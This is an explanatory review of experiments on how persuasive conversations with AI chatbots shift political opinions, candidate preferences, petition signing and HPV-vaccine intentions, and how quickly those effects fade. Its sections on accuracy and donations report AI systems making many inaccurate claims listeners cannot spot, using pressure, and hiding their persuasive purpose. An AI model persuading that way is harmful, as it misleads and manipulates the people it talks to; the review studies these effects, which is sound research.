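# Single-conversation persuasion experiments and the cumulative influence of AI on populations

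## What persuasion experiments measure and what cumulative influence would be

AI persuasion occurs when a program that converses in ordinary language changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. The program is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers have studied AI persuasion mainly through short experiments, most of which involve a single conversation. Much of the public concern, however, is that AI systems in daily use could shift the opinions of a whole population over months or years.

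*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a design typical of these experiments. A British adult signs up through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. A computer picks one political issue, and the participant rates some statements about it from 0 to 100 and writes a short explanation. The participant then chats with a language model instructed to argue for a set position. The chat lasts two to ten turns, and the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards the participant answers the same questions again.

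A regular user's year with a chatbot is quite different from a persuasion experiment. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI every day. Someone who asks one question a day asks 365 a year, mostly about things like recipes, spreadsheets or a letter to the landlord, and occasionally something that touches on politics or health. Nobody chose the topics in advance or recorded the user's opinions at the start, and the assistant may not have been told to argue for anything.

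### How an experiment isolates the effect of a conversation

If a participant rates a policy at 50 before the chat and 58 after it, the AI may not have caused all 8 points. Writing down reasons for a view can change it, people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and some participants guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly.

Researchers randomly assign people either to have the persuasive conversation (the treatment group) or to do something else (the control group). In large samples, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Anything that affects both groups equally then drops out of the comparison. The treatment effect is the average difference in the outcome between the groups. If the treatment group averages 58 afterwards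 and the control group averages 51, the effect is 7 points.

Records of real chats offer no such comparison. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes them as much closer to real life than an experiment, but not designed to identify causes. If a user's views on immigration hardened during a year of asking a chatbot about it, the answers may have hardened them, or the user may have asked because the views were already hardening.

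The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), control participants watched a placebo video on an unrelated subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), control participants turned over a set of cards that favoured one side. An effect measured against such cards is only what the conversation adds to one-sided reading. Other things equal, it should be smaller than an effect measured against an unrelated video, so comparing the two numbers directly is misleading.

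### Points, people and standard deviations

A point is one unit on a 0–100 scale of agreement, belief or candidate preference. A percentage point is one person in every hundred. Hackenburg and colleagues print "pp" for scale points, which invites confusion between the two, and the difference is large. Take three imaginary groups of ten people, each with an average shift of 10 points:

- All ten move from 30 to 40. Nobody has changed sides.
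- Nine stay put and one goes from 0 to 100. One person in ten has changed sides, or 10 percentage points.
- All ten move from 45 to 55. Everybody has changed sides.

Researchers can't tell from an average shift in points how many people now hold a different position, so they have to count those people directly. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-step scale, then recoded any support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0, so the difference between groups is in the percentage of people who express support. Akbulut and colleagues counted "flips", in which a participant crossed the midpoint of 50 in the direction the AI was pushing, separately from cases where an existing belief grew stronger. They report both outcomes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. If 20 in 100 people flip after a chat and 10 in 100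 flip after reading cards, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25, although the share of people who flip has only doubled.

Studies use different scales, so their effects are usually compared in standard deviations (SD), which describe the typical spread of answers in a sample. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a 5-point effect is 0.2 SD. If answers on a five-step scale have an SD of 1.25, an effect of a quarter of a step is also 0.2 SD. One weakness of this conversion is that the same shift in points looks smaller in a sample with very divided opinions than in one where people mostly agree, because the divided sample has a larger SD.

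Retention is the share of the immediate treatment effect that is still present at a later follow-up. If the effect is 8 points on the day and 2 points a month later, retention is 25%. Both figures are differences between treatment and control, so news that moves everyone does not distort them. Dropout can distort retention if the people who return differ from those who don't, for instance in how persuadable they are. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 5,198 people took part and 3,412 answered again five weeks later. To address this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two dates only among participants who had answered at both. A single follow-up also cannot show how the effect changes over time. Retention of 25% after a month is equally consistent with a decline that will soon reach zero and a quick drop to a level that then holds for a year.

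### The parts of cumulative influence

Cumulative influence is the net change in a population's beliefs or behaviour produced by all exposures over a long period, after fading, spillover and counter-influence. For one belief and one direction of change, its parts fit together like this:

**cumulative influence = (reach × dose × effect per dose × retention) + spillover − counter-influence**

| Part | Meaning | In a single-conversation experiment |
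|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of the population that meets the persuasive message at all | The design sets it at everyone in the treatment group |
| Dose | Number and length of persuasive exposures per person reached in the period | The design sets it at one conversation |
| Effect per dose | Average immediate change from one exposure | The experiment estimates it |
| Retention | Share of that change still present at the end | A follow-up survey estimates it for one date |
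| Spillover | Change in people who had no exposure, through contact with people who did | Usually outside the design |
| Counter-influence | Change that opposing messages, corrections and events take back | Absent during the chat, mixed into retention later |

Suppose a message reaches 10% of a country's population, and each person reached encounters it 20 times in a year. If each exposure moves them half a point and a fifth of that movement remains at the end of the year, the direct effect is 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 points averaged over the whole population, or 2 points among the people reached. If conversations between friends add 0.05 points and a rival campaign offsets 0.1, the net change is 0.15 points.

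The formula holds by definition as long as the effect per dose and the retention are averages over the doses people actually received. It does not predict whether a twentieth conversation has as much effect as the first, which would require a model of how doses add up and fade. It also counts only exposures that push people toward or away from the belief in question, so most of a regular user's 365 questions contribute no dose to a belief such as their opinion of a tax.

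A single-conversation experiment measures how much one conversation persuades the people who take part. Chen and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments give participants the message and measure whether they accept it. Outside the laboratory, a campaign must first get people to open the chat and stay in it, which Chen and colleagues count as a separate cost. They also list studying only one conversation per person as a limitation.

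*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a theoretical paper about why people respond so differently to chatbots, argues that a single ten-minute session fixes dose near zero. Such a session can answer questions about first encounters but very little about what develops later. The paper proposes measuring dose by frequency, duration, intensity and spacing as well as by a simple count. It also points out that many chatbots now keep a memory of the user, and that by interaction 500 the user and the chatbot have adapted to each other. This complicates the formula, because the effect per dose may then differ from the effect on a stranger. Whether it would be larger or smaller is an empirical question.

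Retention and counter-influence are hard to separate in practice. Between the chat and the follow-up survey, participants forget arguments, but they also read newspapers and talk to people who disagree, and the survey measures the combined effect. Anyone who uses a retention figure from such a survey should therefore count as counter-influence only what the participants had not already encountered, such as a rival's chatbots. Otherwise, the same opposition is counted twice.

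Cumulative influence, as defined here, can be good or bad. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) define a narrower idea, accumulative AI risk, as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions between users and AI. They note that repetition alone is not harmful, since it also helps people learn, and that anyone assessing the risk has to name the adverse outcome they are looking for.

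### Persuasion and manipulation

One possible adverse outcome is that people were manipulated. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Some AI developers now track manipulation in their safety frameworks.

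El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from how the influence works, from outcome harm, which comes from its results. On their account, manipulation always involves some process harm, even when the person ends up no worse off. Even rational persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, good arguments may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

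They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Selective truth also blurs the distinction. They list cherry-picking among the features that can contribute to harmful persuasion, so an assistant could raise the concern even if it made only true statements.

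A 0–100 scale records how far a participant's opinion moved, but not what moved it. Two participants might both move from 40 to 55 on a minimum-wage question, one because an accurate summary of the evidence convinced them, the other because they read an invented statistic or gave in to guilt. The data would show the same 15-point change for both. Akbulut and colleagues set out to study manipulation, but they call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the change they record may come from either manipulative or ordinary persuasive content.

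To learn about the process, the researchers had to look at the conversations. They used a second language model to label replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. These labels describe what the AI wrote, but they can't establish what persuaded a participant, who may ignore an appeal to guilt and be moved by a good argument in the next sentence.

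The distinction also applies to populations. Many accurate answers that lean the same way could add up to a large influence without any manipulation, and manipulation could be common without changing average opinion. El-Sayed and colleagues still give a reason to study manipulation over long periods: prolonged use allows persuasion in increments so small that people may not notice them.

### From one conversation to a population

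Multiplying an experiment's effect by the number of users would measure cumulative influence only if every user had the equivalent of the experimental conversation, the effect did not fade, and nobody argued back. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt how far people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

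The opposite mistake is to conclude from one exposure's small effect that long use is safe. Li and colleagues object to a similar inference, in which an assessor finds no unacceptable answer in a sample of outputs and declares a system safe for sustained use. They argue that a claim about sustained use needs evidence about sustained use, because modest effects can matter when they persist, reinforce one another or spread across many people.

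A single-exposure experiment can miss an effect that would become large if it accumulated. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 25 points, chance alone typically moves the difference between the group averages by about 1.1 points (25 × √(2/1000)). A true effect of 0.2 points would be too small to detect, and the researchers would report that they found no effect. A hundred such exposures in the same direction would add up to 20 points if none of the effects faded, but to almost nothing if each faded before the next exposure. The single-exposure experiment would have the same result in either case.

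## What one conversation with an AI changes

One conversation with an AI typically moves people's opinion on a political issue by several points out of 100, measured minutes later. Much of the evidence comes from three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 models argue for 707 positions on British politics, with 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. In the average condition, the treatment effect was 9.4 points.

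### Inside the experiment

The computer randomly picks the issue, the group, and the AI's instructions. Varying the instructions lets the researchers compare ways of arguing. The simplest instruction is just to be as persuasive as possible. Others are to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or present facts and evidence. In some conditions, the AI also receives the participant's first rating and written explanation so that it can tailor its arguments.

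Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in the transcripts, and a model with web search scored 466,769 of them for accuracy.

Some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversation added another 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues put these advantages at 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Either way, the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A nine-minute chat contains more material than a 200-word message, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the exchange itself. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

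### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways to make an AI more persuasive:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Using ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
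| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The largest gain came from post-training, everything developers do to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers believe the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in post-training, but OpenAI does not publish what it changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a post-training method. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They report that this raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Many small open models can run on a laptop, so a developer's safeguards on its largest models would not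 stop someone from building a persuasive chatbot. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations produced no detectable gain.

Personalisation never added more than 1 point, even when the researchers trained models on participants' age, gender, party and other details. But these methods gave the AI only a few facts about each participant, so they don't show how persuasive a chatbot could be with a year of someone's conversations in memory.

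Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, prompt and post-training would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

### Why voters in the United States moved less

Candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies because voters often have a settled opinion of them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before three national elections. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, and a computer assigned them an AI that argued for one or the other.

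| Election | Participants | Gap between the two AI groups, in points (95% interval) | Variation in final preferences that the statistical model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 94% |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 80% |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 79% |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard instructions, while the participant counts include people whose AI had other instructions.

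Both groups talked to a persuasive AI, so these gaps are not treatment effects in the usual sense. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each would account for half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. The gaps need this adjustment before they can be compared with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points.

The most likely reason for the small US gap is that Americans already had firm views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. One referee made a similar point in the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), noting that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that people often assume opinions of Trump are very hard to change. The last column of the table fits this explanation. In the US sample, a model based mainly on people's starting preferences left only 6% of the variation in final preferences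 unexplained. This evidence is only suggestive, because the American sample was also more divided at the start, which by itself increases the share of variation that starting preferences explain.

A smaller American experiment by Lin and colleagues offers a better clue, and it suggests that Americans are not hard to persuade in general. It tested views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among the 193 participants without extreme views, those who talked to an AI arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose AI argued for "no".

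The conversation topics also differed between countries. In the US, half the conversations were about policy and half about the candidates' personal qualities, while in Canada and Poland participants discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them. This can't explain much of the difference in results, because the US gap was only about 3.8 points even with the more effective topic.

The changes were large enough to alter how some people said they would vote. Support rose by 3.1 percentage points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump, compared with participants who talked to the opposing AI. In Canada, it rose by 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. All of these figures come from people's answers about how they would vote that day, not from records of votes.

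### AI against skilled persuaders and campaign videos

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI. Control participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

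In the experiments on opinions, the AI shifted its partners' views by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Ordinary online workers shifted them by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 past conversations, by 6.9. The best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament achieved 7.2 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours. The AI also converted 48% of the people who had opposed its position, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

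The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points. The limited AI tied with debaters who had received eight more hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage thus seems to depend on a format that lets it send long messages quickly. It might be smaller in speech or in-person meetings, which the researchers did not test.

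Campaigns usually rely on adverts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people, on two issues, the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their first experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who supported the AI's position on tuition by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the video estimate came from an earlier study, which the researchers reweighted to match the new participants.

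The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and the chats had a median of seven turns. The comparison shows which format persuades people more once they are paying attention, but it doesn't adjust for how much attention each format requires.

In the second experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages were uncertain because effects varied greatly between issues and sides. But on the minimum wage, Claude clearly had a larger effect than Grok (16.7 points versus 10.7). The choice of model can therefore matter about as much as the choice between a conversation and a video.

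### More claims, less accuracy

Most of these experiments suggest that AI changes opinions by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between their conditions. When Lin and colleagues told the AI not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. In the contest with human experts, limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

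In 2026, however, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit when they gave their models the same fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The instructions helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Chen and colleagues also point out that forbidding facts, as Lin and colleagues did, may make a model worse at conversation in general. Supplying information is probably a large part of how AI persuades, but telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

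When an AI is pushed to make more factual claims, a larger share of them can be inaccurate. Across all the conversations in the *Science* experiments, the checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to rely on facts and 78% under other instructions. This version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the conditions that combined everything that increased persuasion, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is nearly seven inaccurate claims. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

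More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

Falsehoods do not seem to persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, however, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one).

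The most plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many supporting claims includes more wrong ones, and listeners can't filter them out. If so, an AI can mislead people on a large scale even if no one told it to deceive.

### From opinions to actions

People's opinions can change without their actions changing, and vice versa. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form. Control participants chatted about a neutral topic.

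The AI raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They clicked 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

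The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They found almost no relation, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, the true correlation could, by the usual approximation, be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. These correlations also compare versions of the AI, not people, so they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to what they do.

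Other results in the paper are more convincing. Fact-based instructions were among the most effective at changing opinions, but in the second experiment they raised petition signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. An AI that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US election, where an AI arguing for a candidate made that candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote.

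An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour, because an AI that changes few minds can still get supporters to act. Estimating how AI affects turnout or donations therefore requires measuring them.

### Are participants just being polite?

Demand effects occur when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Suppose someone answers a question about public ownership of the railways, spends nine minutes with an AI that argues for it, and then answers the same question again. They can easily guess which answer the researchers expect, while a control participant who chatted about recycling has no such hint. If the first person adds 3 points out of politeness, those points become part of the measured treatment effect despite random assignment.

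In the election experiments, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The petition researchers told their AI to hide its purpose, but participants could probably guess it when they were asked to sign the petition they had just discussed.

Agreeing out of politeness costs participants money when the request is for a donation. In the last experiment against human experts, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised average donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Politeness could explain some of this, since £1 is a small sum and participants had only just received it. It is less likely to explain the 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the fundraisers, because both groups heard a request for the same charity and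 could guess equally well what the researchers wanted. Pressure is a more plausible explanation, because participants rated the AI as doing more than the fundraisers to lead them from small commitments to larger ones, and some may have given because refusing had become awkward.

The donations also can't confirm the results on opinions, because effects on donations and opinions are not reliably correlated. The best evidence against demand effects on opinions is that the AI became less persuasive when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies, even though its position was just as obvious. Some of the change in opinion also lasted for months, which would be strange if participants were only being polite. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain most of the change, but none of these comparisons measures how much they do explain.

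### What the design leaves out

The researchers paid people to take part. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but on average they stayed much longer, so they seem to have found the conversation interesting. Still, they had all chosen to take a paid survey. A referee of the election paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, argued that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than the typical voter. If so, the effects would be smaller in the general population than in the experiments.

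The researchers also decided what people talked about. A randomly chosen issue may be unfamiliar to the participant, so a few new facts can make a large difference. The results from Canada and Poland suggest that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the effects, since participants there discussed the issue they cared about most and the gaps were still about 10 points. In the contest with human experts, however, the debaters picked the ten issues they expected to argue most persuasively. This was fair to the humans, but it probably made everyone's effects larger than on typical issues.

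In these experiments, the AI argues only one side. In a real campaign, a voter might hear from both candidates' chatbots, and if the effects simply cancelled, only the difference between them would remain. A campaign using the March 2025 GPT-4o against a rival using the August 2024 version would then have an advantage of about 3.5 points, rather than the newer model's full effect of nearly 12. The effects may not cancel exactly, because the first argument a person hears could make the second less convincing, or the other way round.

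The researchers ask for participants' opinions right after the conversation, while the arguments are fresh and nobody has had a chance to contradict them. When they contacted participants again weeks or months later, most of the change in opinion had disappeared.

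## How quickly the effect of one conversation fades

In the political experiments already described, between a quarter and just over half of the change in opinion remained about a month after the conversation with an AI. Two other studies also followed up with their participants. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could move Americans towards a moderate view on aid to Ukraine. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers.

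| Experiment | Topic | Time until follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | More than a month | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | Tuition and benefits for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, video of a person | Same | 5 weeks | 56% |
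| Walter | US support for Ukraine | 29 days on average | Some |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chatbots | HPV vaccination | 45 days | None detected |
| Sehgal and colleagues, written material | HPV vaccination | 45 days | About a third |

### Measuring what is left

To measure retention, researchers contact both groups again and ask the same questions. Suppose the treatment group averages 58 right after the chat and the control group 51, and a month later the averages are 57 and 54. The treatment effect has fallen from 7 points to 3, mostly because the control group has since moved towards the same view. Someone who looked only at the treatment group would see a 1-point drop and conclude that the effect had barely faded.

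Retention, the share of the initial effect that remains later, is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it is more uncertain than either. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect was 0.363 steps on a five-step scale right after the chat (standard error 0.027) and 0.206 steps five weeks later (standard error 0.032), a retention of 57%. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for retention runs from roughly 38% to 76%. The difference between this 57% and the 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found could therefore be due to chance.

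Dropout is a harder problem if people who lost the change are less likely to answer the follow-up. If a chat moves 100 people by 8 points each, and a month later half have kept the whole change and half have lost it, true retention is 50%. But if everyone who kept the change answers the follow-up and only half of the others do, the researchers hear from 75 people, 50 of whom still hold the new view, and estimate retention at 67%. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their analysis to people who answered both times, which corrects for differences in how persuadable people were on the day of the chat. That doesn't help here, because the 75 people who answered had first moved by 8 points, the same as those who dropped out.

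One way to guard against bias from dropouts is to assume that none of them kept any of the change. In the US election experiment, 16% of participants did not return. When Lin and colleagues counted all of them as having gone back to their original preference, their main retention estimate fell from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would lower Chen and colleagues' estimate more, because about a third of their participants did not return. If 57% of the effect survived among the 66% who came back and none among the rest, overall retention would be about 37%. This figure is pessimistic, since some of those who did not return presumably kept part of the change.

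### The political follow-ups

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up only participants in the first of their three experiments who had talked to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The 36% comes from conversations about ten political issues, and the 42% from conversations about a much broader set. The researchers did not measure how long the larger effect of the March 2025 version lasts, so the extra percentage points might fade faster or more slowly than the rest.

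As a human comparison, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a three-minute video in which a teacher described good students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. They chose the video because it had worked well in earlier research. Its effect fell from 0.349 steps to 0.196, almost exactly in parallel with the chatbot's. Whether the chatbot had introduced itself as an AI or as a human also made no detectable difference at five weeks. People seem to drift back from a new opinion at about the same rate whether they got it from a person or a program, at least on this issue.

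The estimate that about a third of the effect remained in the US election experiment is less reliable than it looks. Lin and colleagues used how far each participant's preference moved during the chat to predict how far it had moved by the follow-up, rather than comparing the two groups at follow-up. If everyone keeps a third of their initial change, the slope is about 0.33. The estimated slope was 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.44.

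Lin and colleagues chose this method because it is more sensitive. In their simulations of 400 scenarios in which part of the effect lasted, it detected a statistically significant lasting effect in 85%, while comparing the groups at follow-up detected one in only 41%. But the computer assigned people to an AI, not to an amount of change, so the slope is a correlation. They argue that other causes are unlikely to distort it, because only about eight minutes passed between the first two answers.

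Random error, however, can affect the answers even when no time passes between them. If someone's real preference is 60, but they carelessly answer 50 at the start, then 60 after the chat and 60 a month later, the data show a 10-point change that fully lasted the month, although the AI did nothing. Even if the AI changed nobody and every answer were a stable preference plus independent random error, the slope would still be close to 0.5. The simulations could not reveal this problem because every simulated difference between the first two answers is a real effect of the AI.

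The comparison of the randomly assigned groups is safer. In that comparison, about three quarters of a point of the original 2.9-point gap between the two AI groups remained (26%), which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results on vote choice were even less stable. The pro-Harris AI's advantage in the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points on the day and 3.0 at follow-up, while the pro-Trump AI's advantage in the share who would vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. It's hard to believe that one effect lasted almost completely while the other vanished, so both figures probably reflect a lot of noise.

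Lin and colleagues describe no follow-up for Canada or Poland, where the immediate effects were much larger. If a quarter of the effect had also lasted in Canada, the 10-point gap would have shrunk to 2.5 points, which would have been easier to interpret.

### A follow-up in disguise

Participants who recognise a follow-up survey may repeat their last answer to look consistent. Walter tried to prevent this in a December 2024 experiment with 811 Americans. They rated how much the US should support Ukraine on a seven-step scale, and the sample excluded anyone who had already picked the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. The treatment group talked for up to six minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to move them to the middle. They ended up 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the control group.

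A month later, Walter invited the same people to what looked like an unrelated survey. It used another researcher's account name, a new layout and colours, and filler questions around the one about Ukraine. About 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. This does not show how much of the effect remained, but it makes it unlikely that politeness or a wish to look consistent fully explains the lasting change.

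Participants in the control group also discussed Ukraine with a chatbot, which Walter had instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion. If that worked, part of the difference between the groups came from control participants becoming more entrenched in their original views.

### The HPV-vaccine trial

Most follow-ups compare a chatbot with no persuasion at all. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author of the HPV trial, says this "isn't really a fair test" because health agencies already have written material. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, therefore compared chatbots with both written material and no persuasion.

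Sehgal and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, and the average was 27 out of 100. About a week later, a computer assigned each parent to one of four groups:

- The first group got no message.
- The second spent at least three minutes on official health material of about 600 words.
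- The third chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes.
- The fourth did the same, but GPT-4o had to keep each reply to three sentences.

The chatbots also received each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, but the written material had the largest immediate effect, at 0.53 SD compared with no message. The effect was 0.48 SD for the chatbot with its usual style and 0.33 SD for the one with short replies. After 15 days, parents who had read the material or talked to the short-reply chatbot still scored higher than the no-message group. After 45 days, only parents who had read the material still scored higher, by 0.17 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28). No group was significantly more likely than the no-message group to report at either date that their child had gone to get the vaccine.

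The chatbots thus had no lasting advantage over a leaflet. The trial is weaker evidence that the leaflet's effect lasts longer. If each chatbot's effect had faded at the same rate as the leaflet's, about 0.15 SD and 0.11 SD would have remained after 45 days. A trial this precise would miss the first about one time in five and the second about half the time. Missing both would be somewhat unlikely, so the chatbots' effects may really have faded faster. But Sehgal and colleagues urge caution about the 45-day results because they recruited fewer parents than planned.

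Dropout adds to the doubt. Right after the session, only 81% of each chatbot group answered the main question, compared with 90% of the no-message group and 87% of the leaflet group. In the chatbot groups, 72 parents opened the survey and left before answering it, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Sehgal and colleagues filled in the missing answers with statistical predictions based on what they knew about each parent. This works if the parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed. If the chat annoyed them into leaving, the chatbots' estimated effects are too high.

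A written list of arguments also did well in Walter's second experiment, on immigration. Some participants read the list, while others talked with GPT-4o or with a person who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them. GPT-4o and the human persuaders had access to the same arguments as the list. Walter found no significant difference between the three groups in how close people were to the middle of the scale right afterwards.

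### Half-lives and plateaus

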